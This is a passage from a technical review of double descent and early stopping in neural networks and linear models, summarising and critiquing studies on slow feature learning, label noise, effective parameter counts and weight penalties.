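Li and colleagues prove that early stopping works under fairly strict assumptions. The inputs form tight clusters, and each cluster belongs to one class, as if every photograph were a slight variation on one of a few typical cats and dogs. Each class is labelled with a number between $-1$ and 1, and $\delta$ is the smallest gap between two of these numbers. The network has a single, sufficiently wide hidden layer, and only the weights leading into that layer are trained, using gradient descent on squared error.

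If at most a fraction $\delta/8$ of the labels in each cluster are wrong, at a certain early step the network very probably gives the right answer for every input near a cluster centre, including all the mislabelled training examples. The number of steps this takes depends on how the clusters are arranged, but not on how many examples there are.

With two classes labelled $-1$ and 1, the gap between labels is 2, so the theorem allows up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster to be wrong. With ten evenly spaced classes, the limit falls below 3%. The paper's MNIST network tolerated far more noise than that, so the theorem's limit is probably much lower than the amount of noise early stopping can handle.

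They also prove that fitting even one wrong label can require a large change in the weights. If two inputs are a small distance $\varepsilon$ apart but their labels are at least $\delta$ apart, the weights must move at least a distance roughly proportional to $\delta/\varepsilon$ from their starting values. For example, fitting a cat labelled as a dog requires a large change in the weights when the training data also contains nearly identical cats labelled correctly.

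However, these proofs do not rule out that the network could still classify new photographs well after its weights have moved that far and it has fitted the wrong labels.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, compare stopping early with fitting all the training data. Logistic regression is a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy loss. Their model has at least as many input dimensions as training examples, so it can fit any set of labels. The inputs are Gaussian, and even the best possible classifier would get a constant share of the labels wrong.

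They prove that with the right stopping time, the error rate approaches the best possible one as the training set grows. For a broad class of these problems, early stopping needs polynomially many examples to get close to that rate, while any linear classifier that fits every training label needs at least exponentially many. A better optimiser would not help if training still fit every label, because the result holds for all such classifiers.

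The stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice, so practitioners have to use a validation set to decide when to stop. Logistic regression uses fixed features, so the result may not hold for a network that learns its own.

### Networks that learn a feature and then overfit

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, study networks whose features change during training. The inputs are random and the training labels are noisy. In their main case, the correct output depends on only one direction in the input space. The network has $m$ hidden units and starts with small output weights.

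At first, the hidden units turn towards the relevant direction, and training and test error fall together over a time that does not depend on $m$. Test error then stays roughly constant, because the output weights must grow to order $\sqrt{m}$ to fit the noise, and they grow slowly. Overfitting starts only after a time of order $m$, so larger networks overfit later if the ratio of examples to weights stays fixed.

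Once the output weights are large enough, training error goes to zero and test error rises. The hidden units also turn away from the useful direction, until their alignment with it is only of order $1/\sqrt{m}$. Test error ends up matching that of a kernel method, which compares inputs using a fixed measure of similarity and so never learns which direction matters. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning" and conclude that training to interpolation is generally worse than stopping early.

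Most of this analysis relies on an approximation from statistical physics, which agrees well with simulations of two-layer networks. The paper's rigorous proofs cover only the early part of training. One shows that overfitting cannot start until a time that grows with the network's width. The paper does not prove that the unlearning happens.

Han and colleagues give a full proof for a different model. Each input has two patches, one with a signal that identifies its class and one with a random background. All correctly labelled examples of a class push the network towards the same signal, while learning the background of one example helps to fit only that example. The network therefore reaches a point where it predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabelled ones. At that point its test error is close to zero.

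Late in training, the mislabelled examples have a high loss and affect the weights much more than the correctly labelled ones, whose loss is already low. The network fits many of the mislabelled examples by memorising their backgrounds. Han and colleagues prove that test error is then at least half the smaller of the two flip rates. If 10% of cats were labelled as dogs and 20% of dogs as cats, test error would be at least 5%.

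This bound depends on an unusual test set, in which each example contains the background of a randomly chosen training example plus some fresh noise. Han and colleagues do this to imitate coincidences that appear in both training and test data, such as grass behind dogs. But it also guarantees that the memorised backgrounds reappear in testing. Memorising them would probably do less harm if the test examples had entirely new backgrounds.

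These analyses also differ on what happens to the useful feature. In Montanari and Urbani's model, the network largely loses it. In Han and colleagues' model, the weight on the signal may shrink for a while but stays positive, and the errors come from memorised backgrounds that outweigh the signal. Test error could be equally high in both cases, but the network would still have the feature only in the second.

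Han and colleagues applied SHAP, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to an answer, to their VGG network. At epochs 1 and 41, the important pixels included the wings of aeroplanes and the outlines of cars. At epochs 81 and 121, many were in the background. But these were mislabelled training images, and the network has to rely on something other than an aeroplane's wings to call it a car. The SHAP results don't show whether the network would still use the wings to recognise a new aeroplane.

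### What it costs to wait for a second minimum

Even if a second descent comes, it may not be worth waiting for. The second minimum can be higher than the first, as in the linear regression example where the most important features came first. Heckel and Yilmaz trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise and got clear epoch-wise double descent, but they still describe stopping at the lowest test error as critical for performance. They found that variance kept rising as training went on, so the second descent in this network did not come from a fall in variance.

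The second descent can also take a long time to arrive. In the example with two directions, fitting a useful weak direction took about 2,700 steps instead of 60, or 45 times as many. The ratio may differ in real networks, but Nakkiran and colleagues trained theirs for 4,000 epochs. When validation error starts to rise, nobody can tell from the curve whether a second descent will follow or how low the error will go.

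However, the later minimum in test error is sometimes lower than the earlier one, as it was for some of Nakkiran and colleagues' networks with 10% label noise. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová report that larger, deeper image networks did best after fitting all the random labels, which the analyses of shallow networks do not explain. Stopping early may also help very little. In one kernel method that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová solve exactly, it lowers test error by only a few tenths of a percentage point over much of the range where it helps.

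Training past the first minimum takes more computing time, but it need not reduce accuracy if someone keeps the checkpoint from that point.

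## The view that slow features are learned late

In the previous section's example, stopping early did little harm because the weak direction hardly mattered. If the weak direction matters as much as the strong one, the error on new data can fall while gradient descent fits the strong direction, rise as the weight on that direction picks up noise, and fall again as gradient descent fits the weak direction. On this account, a network in the overfitting phase is still learning something useful, and the second descent begins once the benefit of that learning outweighs the damage from noise.

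### Two U-shaped curves added together

Heckel and Yilmaz worked this out for linear regression with many more examples than features. As before, the label is $y = x\cdot\beta + \varepsilon$, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and the features are independent. Each feature now has its own variance $\lambda_i$. For a model with weights $w$, the average squared error on new data is

$$\sigma^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i (w_i - \beta_i)^2.$$

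The figures below leave out the first term, the unavoidable noise in the new labels.

With so many examples, the features are nearly uncorrelated in the training set, and gradient descent fits each weight almost independently of the others. The weight that best fits the training labels is $\beta_i + \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ arises because the noise happens to line up slightly with the feature. It averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2/(n\lambda_i)$. As in the previous section, gradient descent from zero covers a share $s_i = 1-(1-\eta_i\lambda_i)^t$ of the distance to this weight in $t$ steps, where $\eta_i$ is the step size for feature $i$. So

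$$w_i(t) - \beta_i = -(1-s_i)\beta_i + s_i\delta_i.$$

Squaring this, averaging over the noise and multiplying by $\lambda_i$ gives the feature's contribution to the error:

$$U_i(t) = \lambda_i\beta_i^2(1-\eta_i\lambda_i)^{2t} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1-(1-\eta_i\lambda_i)^t\big)^2.$$

The first part is squared bias, which falls as the model learns the feature. The second is variance, which grows as the model also fits noise. Together they form a U-shaped curve, and a larger $\eta_i\lambda_i$ puts the bottom of the U earlier in training. Heckel and Yilmaz prove that the true error is very likely to stay close to the sum of these curves over all features. In their simulations with 700 features and 4,200 examples, the sum was slightly too low but had the right shape.

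Their example has two features. The first has $\beta = 1.5$ and variance 1, and the second has $\beta = 10$ and a standard deviation of only 0.15, so its variance is 0.0225. Both have $\lambda\beta^2 = 2.25$, which makes them equally important for predicting the label. But with a step size of 0.05 for both, gradient descent fits the first about 44 times as fast. With $\sigma^2/n$ set to 2 for illustration, the errors are:

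| Steps | 0 | 16 | 80 | 200 | 670 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast feature | 2.25 | 1.06 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Slow feature | 2.25 | 2.17 | 1.89 | 1.52 | 1.06 | 1.63 | 1.99 |
| Total | 4.50 | 3.23 | 3.83 | 3.52 | 3.06 | 3.63 | 3.99 |

The total error reaches its first minimum at step 16, then rises until about step 80 because the fast feature is overfitting. Over the same steps, the error from the slow feature drops from 2.17 to 1.89, too little to show in the total. The second descent starts once the fast feature has no more noise to fit. It lasts until about step 670, after which the slow feature overfits too and the total error climbs towards 4.

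In this example, training to a second minimum gives lower error than stopping at the first only when $\sigma^2/n$ is between 0.7 and about 2.2. At 0.7 or below, the fast feature overfits so mildly that the total error never rises before the slow feature is learned, so there is only one minimum. Above about 2.2, there are two minima, but the first is lower.

### Matching the step sizes

A model can do better than either minimum if both features reach their lowest error at the same time. Heckel and Yilmaz show that feature $i$ is at its best at step $t$ if its step size is

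$$\eta_i = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\left[1 - \left(\frac{\sigma^2/n}{\lambda_i\beta_i^2 + \sigma^2/n}\right)^{1/t}\right].$$

Both features are at their best at step 15 if the fast one has a step size of about 0.049 and the slow one about 2.18. Each then contributes 1.06 to the error, for a total of 2.12, compared with 3.23 and 3.06 at the two original minima. Double descent disappears, but the model still overfits if training continues, with the error climbing to 4, so stopping at the right time matters even more than before.

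The formula requires the true weights and the variance of every feature, which nobody knows in practice. Heckel and Yilmaz suggest treating the step sizes as settings to tune.

### Fast and slow layers

To apply the idea to neural networks, Heckel and Yilmaz look at layers instead of input features. For a network with one hidden layer, they prove an upper bound on test error made of the same two kinds of term, one set falling and the other rising at different speeds. The required width grows as the tenth power of the number of examples, so 1,000 examples would need about $10^{30}$ hidden units, though they note that a better proof could lower the exponent. The weights of a network this wide barely move from their starting values, and it behaves almost like a linear model. Also, the test error may not dip twice even if its upper bound does.

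In a simulation, a two-layer network trained on data with no label noise still showed double descent when both layers had the same step size. Making the second layer's step size 80 times smaller removed the double descent and lowered the error.

They then tested the five-layer image network from the previous section. To see which layers would learn fastest, they computed how strongly changes to the weights affect the outputs at the start of training. The changes with the strongest effect were mostly to the final layer, so it should learn much faster than the four convolutional layers before it. When they gave the final layer a smaller step size, double descent disappeared and the lowest test error reached during training fell. Slowing the learning of the later half of the layers in a ResNet-18 also removed double descent.

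These experiments are good evidence that the relative speed of the layers matters, but they are weaker evidence about what the slow layers learn. In the regression example, the data has a slowly learned feature that is useful by construction, whereas in the image networks it is the layers that learn at different speeds. The convolutional layers might be learning useful features late, but slowing the final layer could also help just by delaying when it fits the wrong labels.

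### A teacher and a student

Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, reach the same explanation with a different linear model. A "teacher" computes labels from hidden quantities $z$, which all vary equally and, on average, affect the labels equally. A "student" receives only $x = F^\top z$, where the matrix $F$ stretches some directions more than others. They compare $z$ to the underlying factors that make up a scene and $x$ to the pixels of a photograph. The student fits a linear function of $x$ by gradient descent.

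In their main case, $F$ stretches one group of directions $\kappa$ times as much as the rest. They show that the student's error depends on only two numbers:

$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + Q - 2R).$$

$R$ measures how well the student's weights line up with the teacher's, and $Q$ measures the size of the student's weights, both after allowing for the stretching. The error falls only while $R$ grows more than half as fast as $Q$.

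Suppose half of the directions are fast. A student that has learned these perfectly and nothing else has $R = Q = 0.5$ and an error of 0.25. If its weights then grow to fit noise, $Q$ might reach 0.9 while $R$ stays at 0.5, raising the error to 0.45. If it later learns much of the slow group, so that $R = 0.8$ and $Q = 1$, the error falls to 0.2.

At $\kappa = 100{,}000$, the student learns the slow group of features so slowly that it practically never reaches the last stage, and the error follows an ordinary U-shaped curve. At smaller values of $\kappa$, the error falls a second time. Pezeshki and colleagues say that at $\kappa = 100$ the student learns some features 100 times faster than others, but in their equations speed depends on the square of the stretching, so the ratio should be 10,000.

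The main formulas in the paper produce double descent without label noise, probably because the labels depend on slow features that the student has not yet learned. The student can overfit to the part of the labels that the fast features cannot explain, as it would to noise. On this account, double descent does not require wrong labels, although the experiments on image networks found no epoch-wise double descent without them.

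Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise and different penalties on large weights, averaging over 50 runs. With a large penalty, the network did not overfit. With a medium penalty, test error followed a U-shaped curve, and with a small one, it showed double descent. The linear model behaves in the same way, because slow features need large weights and a penalty keeps it from learning them. But a penalty also makes it harder for a network to fit wrong labels, so an explanation based only on how much the network can fit would predict much the same pattern.

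### How much noise it takes

In Heckel and Yilmaz's example, the slow feature eventually overfits too, so training to the end is never best. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, study a case where training to the end can be best. They also use linear regression, but the noise affects only directions that vary more than average in the training set.

All features have the same true variance in their model. Directions differ in speed only because a finite training set happens to vary more along some of them. If $\lambda$ is the variance of the training examples along a direction and $\nu$ is the noise level, a direction with $\lambda \ge 1$ contributes

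$$(1-\eta\lambda)^{2t} + \frac{\nu}{\lambda}\big(1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t\big)^2,$$

while a direction with $\lambda < 1$ contributes only $(1-\eta\lambda)^{2t}$, which never rises.

Double descent appears when the number of features is close to the number of examples. With far fewer features, all the directions vary by similar amounts, so none is learned much more slowly than the others. With far more features, the directions that the examples cover all vary strongly, so noise affects all of them and no slow direction is free of noise.

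Double descent also appears only when noise exceeds a threshold. Just above the threshold, the second descent ends lower than the first, so early stopping loses some accuracy. At higher noise levels, the first minimum is lower than the second, so early stopping works well even though the curve has two descents.

Stephenson and Lee looked for these thresholds in ResNet18s of four widths, trained on CIFAR-10 with 0 to 10% label noise and ten runs for each setting. The two narrower networks showed little or no double descent at any noise level. In the standard network and a wider one, a small peak in test error first appeared at 2.5% noise. The standard network had its lowest test error at the end of training for noise between 2.5% and 5%, and the wider one for noise between 2.5% and 7.5%. At 10%, both networks had lower test error at the first minimum than at the end of training. The linear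 model also predicts that double descent should disappear in very large networks, but Stephenson and Lee did not see this and suspect their networks were too small.

The pattern of thresholds fits well, but the assumption about noise is hard to justify. Li and colleagues' measurements, described in the previous section, imply that random wrong labels lie mostly outside the few strong directions. Stephenson and Lee instead put all the noise inside the stronger directions, and they say that finding the right noise model for deep networks is still an open problem. Double descent doesn't depend on their assumption about noise, since it also occurs in the two-feature example, where noise affects both features equally. But with such noise the slow feature eventually overfits too, so training to the end cannot be the best choice.

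### Removing the slow features

If slow but useful features cause the second descent, removing them from the data should eliminate that descent. Stephenson and Lee tested this with principal components, directions in the image data ordered by how much the images vary along them. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, but the 100 largest components account for 90% of the variance. These mostly describe large-scale patterns of light and colour, while the smaller components describe finer detail.

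Stephenson and Lee added label noise and trained ResNet18s on images after removing increasing numbers of the smallest components. Double descent weakened, then disappeared when only the 100 largest components were left. Test error also increased, as expected if the removed components were useful. The networks could still fit the modified training set, so a loss of fitting ability doesn't explain why double descent disappeared.

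However, the test images kept all of their components, so the network was trained on blurred images and tested on sharp ones. This mismatch could account for some of the extra test error and might also change the shape of the curve. The experiment also relies on small components being slow to learn. That is true in linear regression, but Stephenson and Lee say it may hold only loosely in a deep network.

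Their other experiment changed the final layer instead of the data. They trained a ResNet18 for some number of epochs, then replaced its final-layer weights with an approximation of those that training would eventually reach if the earlier layers stayed fixed. A formula gives this approximation, so no further training is needed. When they repeated this at different epochs, the test error curve showed no double descent at any label noise level they tried, from 0 to 40%. With label noise, the error was also lower than in ordinary training.

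Heckel and Yilmaz removed double descent by slowing the final layer's training, and Stephenson and Lee removed it by moving that layer directly to its fully trained state. Both results are consistent with the idea of overlapping curves. If the fast feature in the table had been fully fitted from the start, its contribution would stay at 2.00, and the total would fall smoothly from 4.25 to 3.06 as the model learned the slow feature.

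In the final-layer experiment, the replacement weights were fitted to the same noisy labels, yet test error showed no peak. So even at the epochs where ordinary training gives high test error, the earlier layers computed features that could support a better classifier. However, the formula approximates cross-entropy loss as squared error, which may make the replacement weights less sensitive to wrong labels than weights learned by ordinary training.

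### What a second layer changes

These linear models all train only one layer of weights. Olmin and Lindsten (2024) add a second layer in *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks*. The network still computes a linear function, but each direction's overall weight $z$ is the product of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight. They choose starting weights that let every direction train independently.

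Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the inputs along a direction and $c$ the strength with which that direction varies together with the label. With small steps, one trained layer gives the first equation below. Two layers that start with equal weights and share a learning rate $\eta$ give the second:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} \propto c - \lambda z, \qquad\qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = 2\eta z\,(c - \lambda z).$$

The one-layer and two-layer networks reach the same final weight, $c/\lambda$. The speed of learning depends only on $\lambda$ with one layer, but mainly on $c$ with two. A two-layer network can therefore be slow to learn a direction along which the images vary a lot, if that direction has little to do with the labels. The extra factor $z$ also makes learning slow at first when the starting weights are small, so the direction's error plateaus before it drops.

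Each direction's error curve can fall, rise or form a U, but it cannot descend twice by itself. Adding two overlapping curves does not guarantee a second descent, because if both bend upwards everywhere between their minima, their sum does too and has only one minimum. Olmin and Lindsten show that for the total error to descend twice, at least one curve must have an inflection point between the earliest and the latest minimum.

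With one layer and two directions, this can happen only if the rise in the fast direction's error starts to level off before the slow direction reaches its best point. If both weights start at zero, this requires

$$\log\frac{2}{\rho_1} \le \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}\log\frac{1}{\rho_2},$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the shares of the final fast and slow weights that come from noise. If noise makes up half of the fast weight and 80% of the slow one, the fast direction must have at least 6.2 times the variance. If it makes up only 10% of the slow weight, even equal variances satisfy the condition. So slow directions with little noise make double descent easier to get, as in Stephenson and Lee's model, although meeting the condition doesn't guarantee it.

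A two-layer network can also meet the condition if the slow direction is still on its plateau when the fast one reaches its minimum. In simulations with ten directions, making some of them vary more produced double descent with either one or two layers, but making one direction more strongly related to the label produced it only with two. Adding one layer therefore changes which features are slow, and Olmin and Lindsten leave open what else might matter in deep networks.

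### The conflict with effective model complexity

Nakkiran and colleagues hypothesise that test error peaks when effective model complexity is close to the number of training examples. The two-feature example never reaches that point, because two weights cannot fit a large set of noisy labels however long training lasts. The model stays under-parameterised, so under the hypothesis further training should only help, but the error rises between steps 16 and 80. This result conflicts with the hypothesis if it is applied to linear regression, although Nakkiran and colleagues proposed it for neural networks.

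Stephenson and Lee describe their final-layer method as, strictly speaking, a counterexample to the hypothesis, because it passes the interpolation threshold without double descent. This is less convincing, since the hypothesis allows test error to rise or fall near the threshold and so doesn't require a peak. The hypothesis also better explains why, in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, changes that made a network fit its training set later also delayed the peak. Differences in how fast features are learned don't explain this by themselves.

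The evidence on variance is mixed. In the linear model, every variance term only grows, so the second descent must come from falling bias. Heckel and Yilmaz also found that variance rose in their five-layer network. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Variance*, found nearly the opposite in standard image networks with 20% of the training labels shuffled. They trained five networks on random halves of the training set and counted how often each one disagreed with the majority. Variance measured this way rose and fell almost exactly with test error, while bias fell quickly and then stayed low. The researchers could not explain why the variance falls late in training.

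The two findings may be compatible, because they measure different things. Heckel and Yilmaz measured how far the networks' outputs differ, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues measured whether their answers do. Suppose five networks give a photograph of a cat these scores, where a positive score means "cat":

| | Scores | Variance of scores | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the peak | 0.3, −0.2, 0.4, −0.1, 0.6 | 0.09 | 2 |
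| Later | 1.3, 0.4, 1.6, 0.2, 2.0 | 0.48 | 0 |

The scores differ much more in the later row, but all five answers now agree. A slow feature that helps to identify cats could cause this by raising every score while noise continues to spread them out. So a fall in disagreement is consistent with the slow-feature account but doesn't favor it over other explanations.

Another observation from Zhang and colleagues' work on variance fits the linear model less well. In that model, more noise should make the first minimum come earlier. Doubling $\sigma^2/n$ from 1 to 2 in the two-feature example moves the fast feature's best point from step 23 to step 15. But they found that the amount of label noise did not seem to change the epoch of the first minimum for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. A small shift might be hard to see in their curves.

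### Do linear features stand for learned ones?

Linear regression only changes the weights on the features it is given, whereas a deep network has to build its features and may change them during training. The linear results closely describe only networks so wide that their features hardly change. For ordinary networks, they show that different learning speeds can produce double descent, but they don't show that the second descent comes from useful features the network had lacked.

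Results from particle physics suggest that differences in learning speed could matter outside experiments with wrong labels. In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025), networks sorted simulated collider events into four classes. Epoch-wise double descent appeared with 7 million events in their natural, very uneven proportions, but not with 800,000 events spread evenly over the classes. The paper suggests this is because uneven classes change how fast the network learns individual features. However, the two training sets also differed in size, and the curves show test loss, not test error.

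*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by tracking a network's features separately from the final layer that uses them. It attributes its example of epoch-wise double descent to deteriorating features and a final layer poorly matched to them, and attributes both to unusual training settings. Deteriorating features are hard to reconcile with a steady build-up of slow features, and with Stephenson and Lee's final-layer experiment, in which the earlier layers seemed to remain useful throughout. If features do get worse during the overfitting phase, part of the second descent could be the network recovering what it had already learned.

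## The view that the second descent is smoother fitting, not new knowledge

A second descent may not require a network to learn anything new. Past the interpolation threshold, many settings of the weights fit every training label, including the wrong ones, but give different answers on new inputs. A cat photograph mislabelled as a dog can change the answers for many other cats in a jagged fit, but only for almost identical photographs in a smoother one. If training picks smoother fits as networks grow, test error can fall even though the features are no better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version of this explanation in which, far past the threshold, training may select a smoother fit or one with smaller weights, and variance falls.

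### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the usual plot joins two curves that measure different things. They reran Belkin and colleagues' experiments on methods other than neural networks, mainly with 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The original decision tree experiment added leaves first and then trees. Curth and colleagues varied each separately, and found that adding leaves with the number of trees fixed made test error either follow a U or fall and level off, while adding trees with the number of leaves fixed only lowered it.

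The peak therefore comes at the point where the experiment switches from adding leaves to adding trees. Switching earlier moved the peak or removed it. Boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, gave the same result.

Linear regression is a harder case because the number of features seems to be the only thing to vary. But Curth and colleagues prove that past the threshold, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step finds the $n$ directions that the training inputs span, without using the labels, and the second fits one weight for each direction. Extra features improve the directions, but the number of fitted weights stays at $n$.

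This let them vary the two separately. When they kept only the 2,500 or 5,000 directions along which the inputs vary most and then added features, the peak moved or disappeared. They produced curves with several peaks by alternating between adding directions and adding features. Some models had a second descent without ever fitting the training set.

These experiments show that a second descent does not depend on interpolation itself. They are less convincing as a reason to dismiss double descent, because anyone who adds features to a regression in the ordinary way will still see the peak.

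### Counting effective parameters

Curth and colleagues also propose a different measure of model size. Many methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, $\hat f(x) = \sum_i s_i(x)\,y_i$. If each label has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the noise gives the prediction a variance of $\sigma^2\sum_i s_i(x)^2$. For $m$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$, they define the effective number of parameters as

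$$p_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x_j)^2.$$

The simplest case is the $k$-nearest-neighbour method, which averages the labels of the $k$ most similar training examples. Each label has weight $1/k$, so the squared weights add up to $1/k$ and $p_{\text{eff}} = n/k$. With 1,000 training photographs, copying the nearest one's label uses 1,000 effective parameters. Averaging the nearest ten uses 100, and averaging all 1,000 uses one.

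In linear regression, the count for new inputs is $n/\sigma^2$ times the variance from label noise. For the earlier example with 100 training examples and independent features, this gives:

| Number of features | 50 | 90 | 98 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective parameters, training inputs | 50 | 90 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Effective parameters, new inputs | 102 | 1,000 | 9,800 | 1,111 | 101 | 11 |

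Past the threshold, the model predicts each training example's own label, so the count for training inputs stays at 100. For new inputs, the model with 1,000 features averages over many labels and has the lowest count in the table. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the count for new inputs, the curves for trees, boosting and regression became U-shaped, without a second descent.

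Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that this count is implicitly defined through the error it is supposed to explain. The regression example supports their objection, because there the count is just the variance multiplied by a constant. It shows that large models are less sensitive to noise but doesn't explain why. The count can still be useful, because it can be computed without labels for the new inputs. In one boosting example, it helped Curth and colleagues choose between models that all had zero training error.

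Allerbo and Schön measure complexity by how much a model's features differ from one input to another. With their measure, double descent disappears for neural networks and boosting, where training changes the features, but remains for random features and random forests, where Curth and colleagues made it disappear. They point out that in Belkin and colleagues' digit networks, the second descent began exactly where the method of choosing starting weights changed. But Allerbo and Schön's own CIFAR-10 networks all started from random weights, and their test error still had a second descent when plotted against width.

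The length of the weight vector is another possible measure of a model's capacity. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied it in linear and random-feature models in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*. Past the threshold, the weights get shorter as the model grows, and test error falls with them, so a plot of test error against length shows no second descent. But short weights are only part of the explanation, because a model past the threshold has lower test error than a smaller one with weights of the same length.

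### Wider neural networks

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) extends the count of effective parameters to neural networks. A small step of gradient descent changes a network's outputs almost linearly. With squared error, that change is a weighted sum of the differences between the labels and the current predictions. Adding up all the steps gives an approximate weight for each training label in each final prediction.

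They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. As the networks got wider, the effective count for training images kept rising, but the count for test images fell once the networks passed the interpolation threshold. This suggests that wider networks depend less on individual training labels when they classify new images. The link to noise is looser than in linear regression, because the labels also affect the features and so the weights in the sum.

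Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, instead count the directions in which the training data determine the network's weights. They use the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training loss, whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. The effective dimensionality is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z},$$

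where $z$ is a positive constant. With $z = 1$ and eigenvalues of 99, 9, 1 and 0.01, the four directions contribute 0.99, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.01, for a total of 2.4.

In one small network with 2,181 weights, they made a large change to the weights along the 500 flattest directions, and every point kept its classification. A change about 100 times smaller along the three steepest directions moved the class boundary substantially.

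For ResNet18s on CIFAR-100, widening the network past the point of near-zero training loss lowered the effective dimensionality, and test loss fell with it. The relationship held only for networks that had almost fitted their training data. Double descent in these runs appeared in test loss but not in test error. Maddox and colleagues had to corrupt 20% of the labels to get it in test error.

Curth and colleagues point out that effective dimensionality cannot explain double descent in linear regression, because it doesn't fall past the threshold. For squared error, the Hessian is proportional to $X^\top X$, and adding a feature can't make any of its nonzero eigenvalues smaller, so with $z$ fixed, effective dimensionality never falls. Maddox and colleagues report a fall in their own linear example, which is hard to reconcile with this. Still, effective dimensionality seems to describe some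 deep networks rather than cause the second descent in general.

### Simple solutions in flexible models

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that double descent is neither new nor unique to deep learning. He cites the early work from 1989 and the curves in simpler models, and attributes the effect to the combination of a flexible model and a preference for simple solutions.

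One of his examples is a polynomial with terms up to $x^{15}$ and a penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$, where $w_j$ is the weight on $x^j$ and $\gamma > 1$. Because the penalty grows with $j$, the model fits a straight line when the points lie on one and uses higher powers only when they are needed to fit the data. On three test problems, it did at least as well as ordinary polynomials of order 2 and order 15 at every training set size.

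Wilson also thinks that older theory already covers such models. The bound on test error in the first section depended on the number of possible classifiers, which made it useless for neural networks. He prefers a version that gives each classifier $h$ a probability $P(h)$ before anyone sees the training data:

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

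If classifiers with short descriptions get higher probabilities, a huge network can have a low bound on its error as long as training produces a classifier that compresses well. Wilson cites one such bound, which limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

He argues that the second descent happens because flat solutions, which compress well, take up a growing share of the possible weight settings as a network gets larger. This makes them easy to find, even without gradient descent. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until some fitted the training data. The resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained normally.

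Wilson says it is an open question why larger models favour compressible solutions. He also lists feature learning among the things that do set neural networks apart, so his argument allows for large networks also having better features.

### A single network against an average of many

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, suggest that much of the peak comes from relying on a single network. Cross-entropy loss is the length of a code that stores the correct labels using the network's probabilities. This lets them apply the theory of universal compression, which studies how well a code can compress data whose source isn't known in advance.

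Cheng and Spiegel compare the trained network with a Bayes predictor, which averages over all possible weights and counts more heavily those that fit the training data and seemed plausible beforehand. Their upper bound on the excess test loss has four terms: the mismatch between the true distribution and the nearest one the network can represent, the unavoidable loss from not knowing the right weights, the loss from a poor choice of prior probabilities, and the gap between the trained network and the Bayes predictor. The unavoidable loss can't fall as the set of possible networks grows, so it can't cause a second descent. Cheng and Spiegel suspect that the second descent comes from the gap between the trained network and the Bayes predictor.

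To test this, they trained five-layer image networks of different widths on CIFAR-10. They approximated the Bayes predictor by adding noise to gradient descent and averaging the probabilities from eight runs. With 20% of the labels replaced at random, the test loss of single networks peaked near the threshold, but the test loss of the averaged predictions had no pronounced peak.

They then replaced all the labels with random ones, so the best possible prediction was 10% for every class, which gives a loss of $\log 10$, or 2.303. At one width near the peak, single networks had an average loss of 8.659, and the averaged predictor had a loss of 2.303.

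The single networks still had a second descent in test loss as they got wider. Since no feature of an image can predict a random label, that descent can't have come from useful features. This is good evidence that smoother fitting can cause a second descent on its own, but only in loss. When test labels are random, every network has an expected error of 90%, and the loss can fall only because the network becomes less confident.

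Cheng and Spiegel also found that, with 20% label noise, averaging at least 32 normally trained networks removed the peak in test error. They did not estimate the other terms of their bound for these networks, so they can't say how much of the peak the gap explains in general.

### What removes the peak

A penalty on large weights can remove the peak without any averaging. Suppose that linear regression minimises $\|y - Xw\|^2 + \kappa\|w\|^2$. For independent features with equal variance, the best value of $\kappa$ on average is $p\sigma^2/\|\beta\|^2$. The earlier example in which more data made things worse had 1,000 features, $\|\beta\| = 1$ and noise of variance 0.01, so the best $\kappa$ is 10 for every size of training set. Standard formulas for large problems then give these errors beyond the unavoidable noise:

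| Training examples | 500 | 900 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.51 | 0.19 | 1.1 | infinite | 0.10 |
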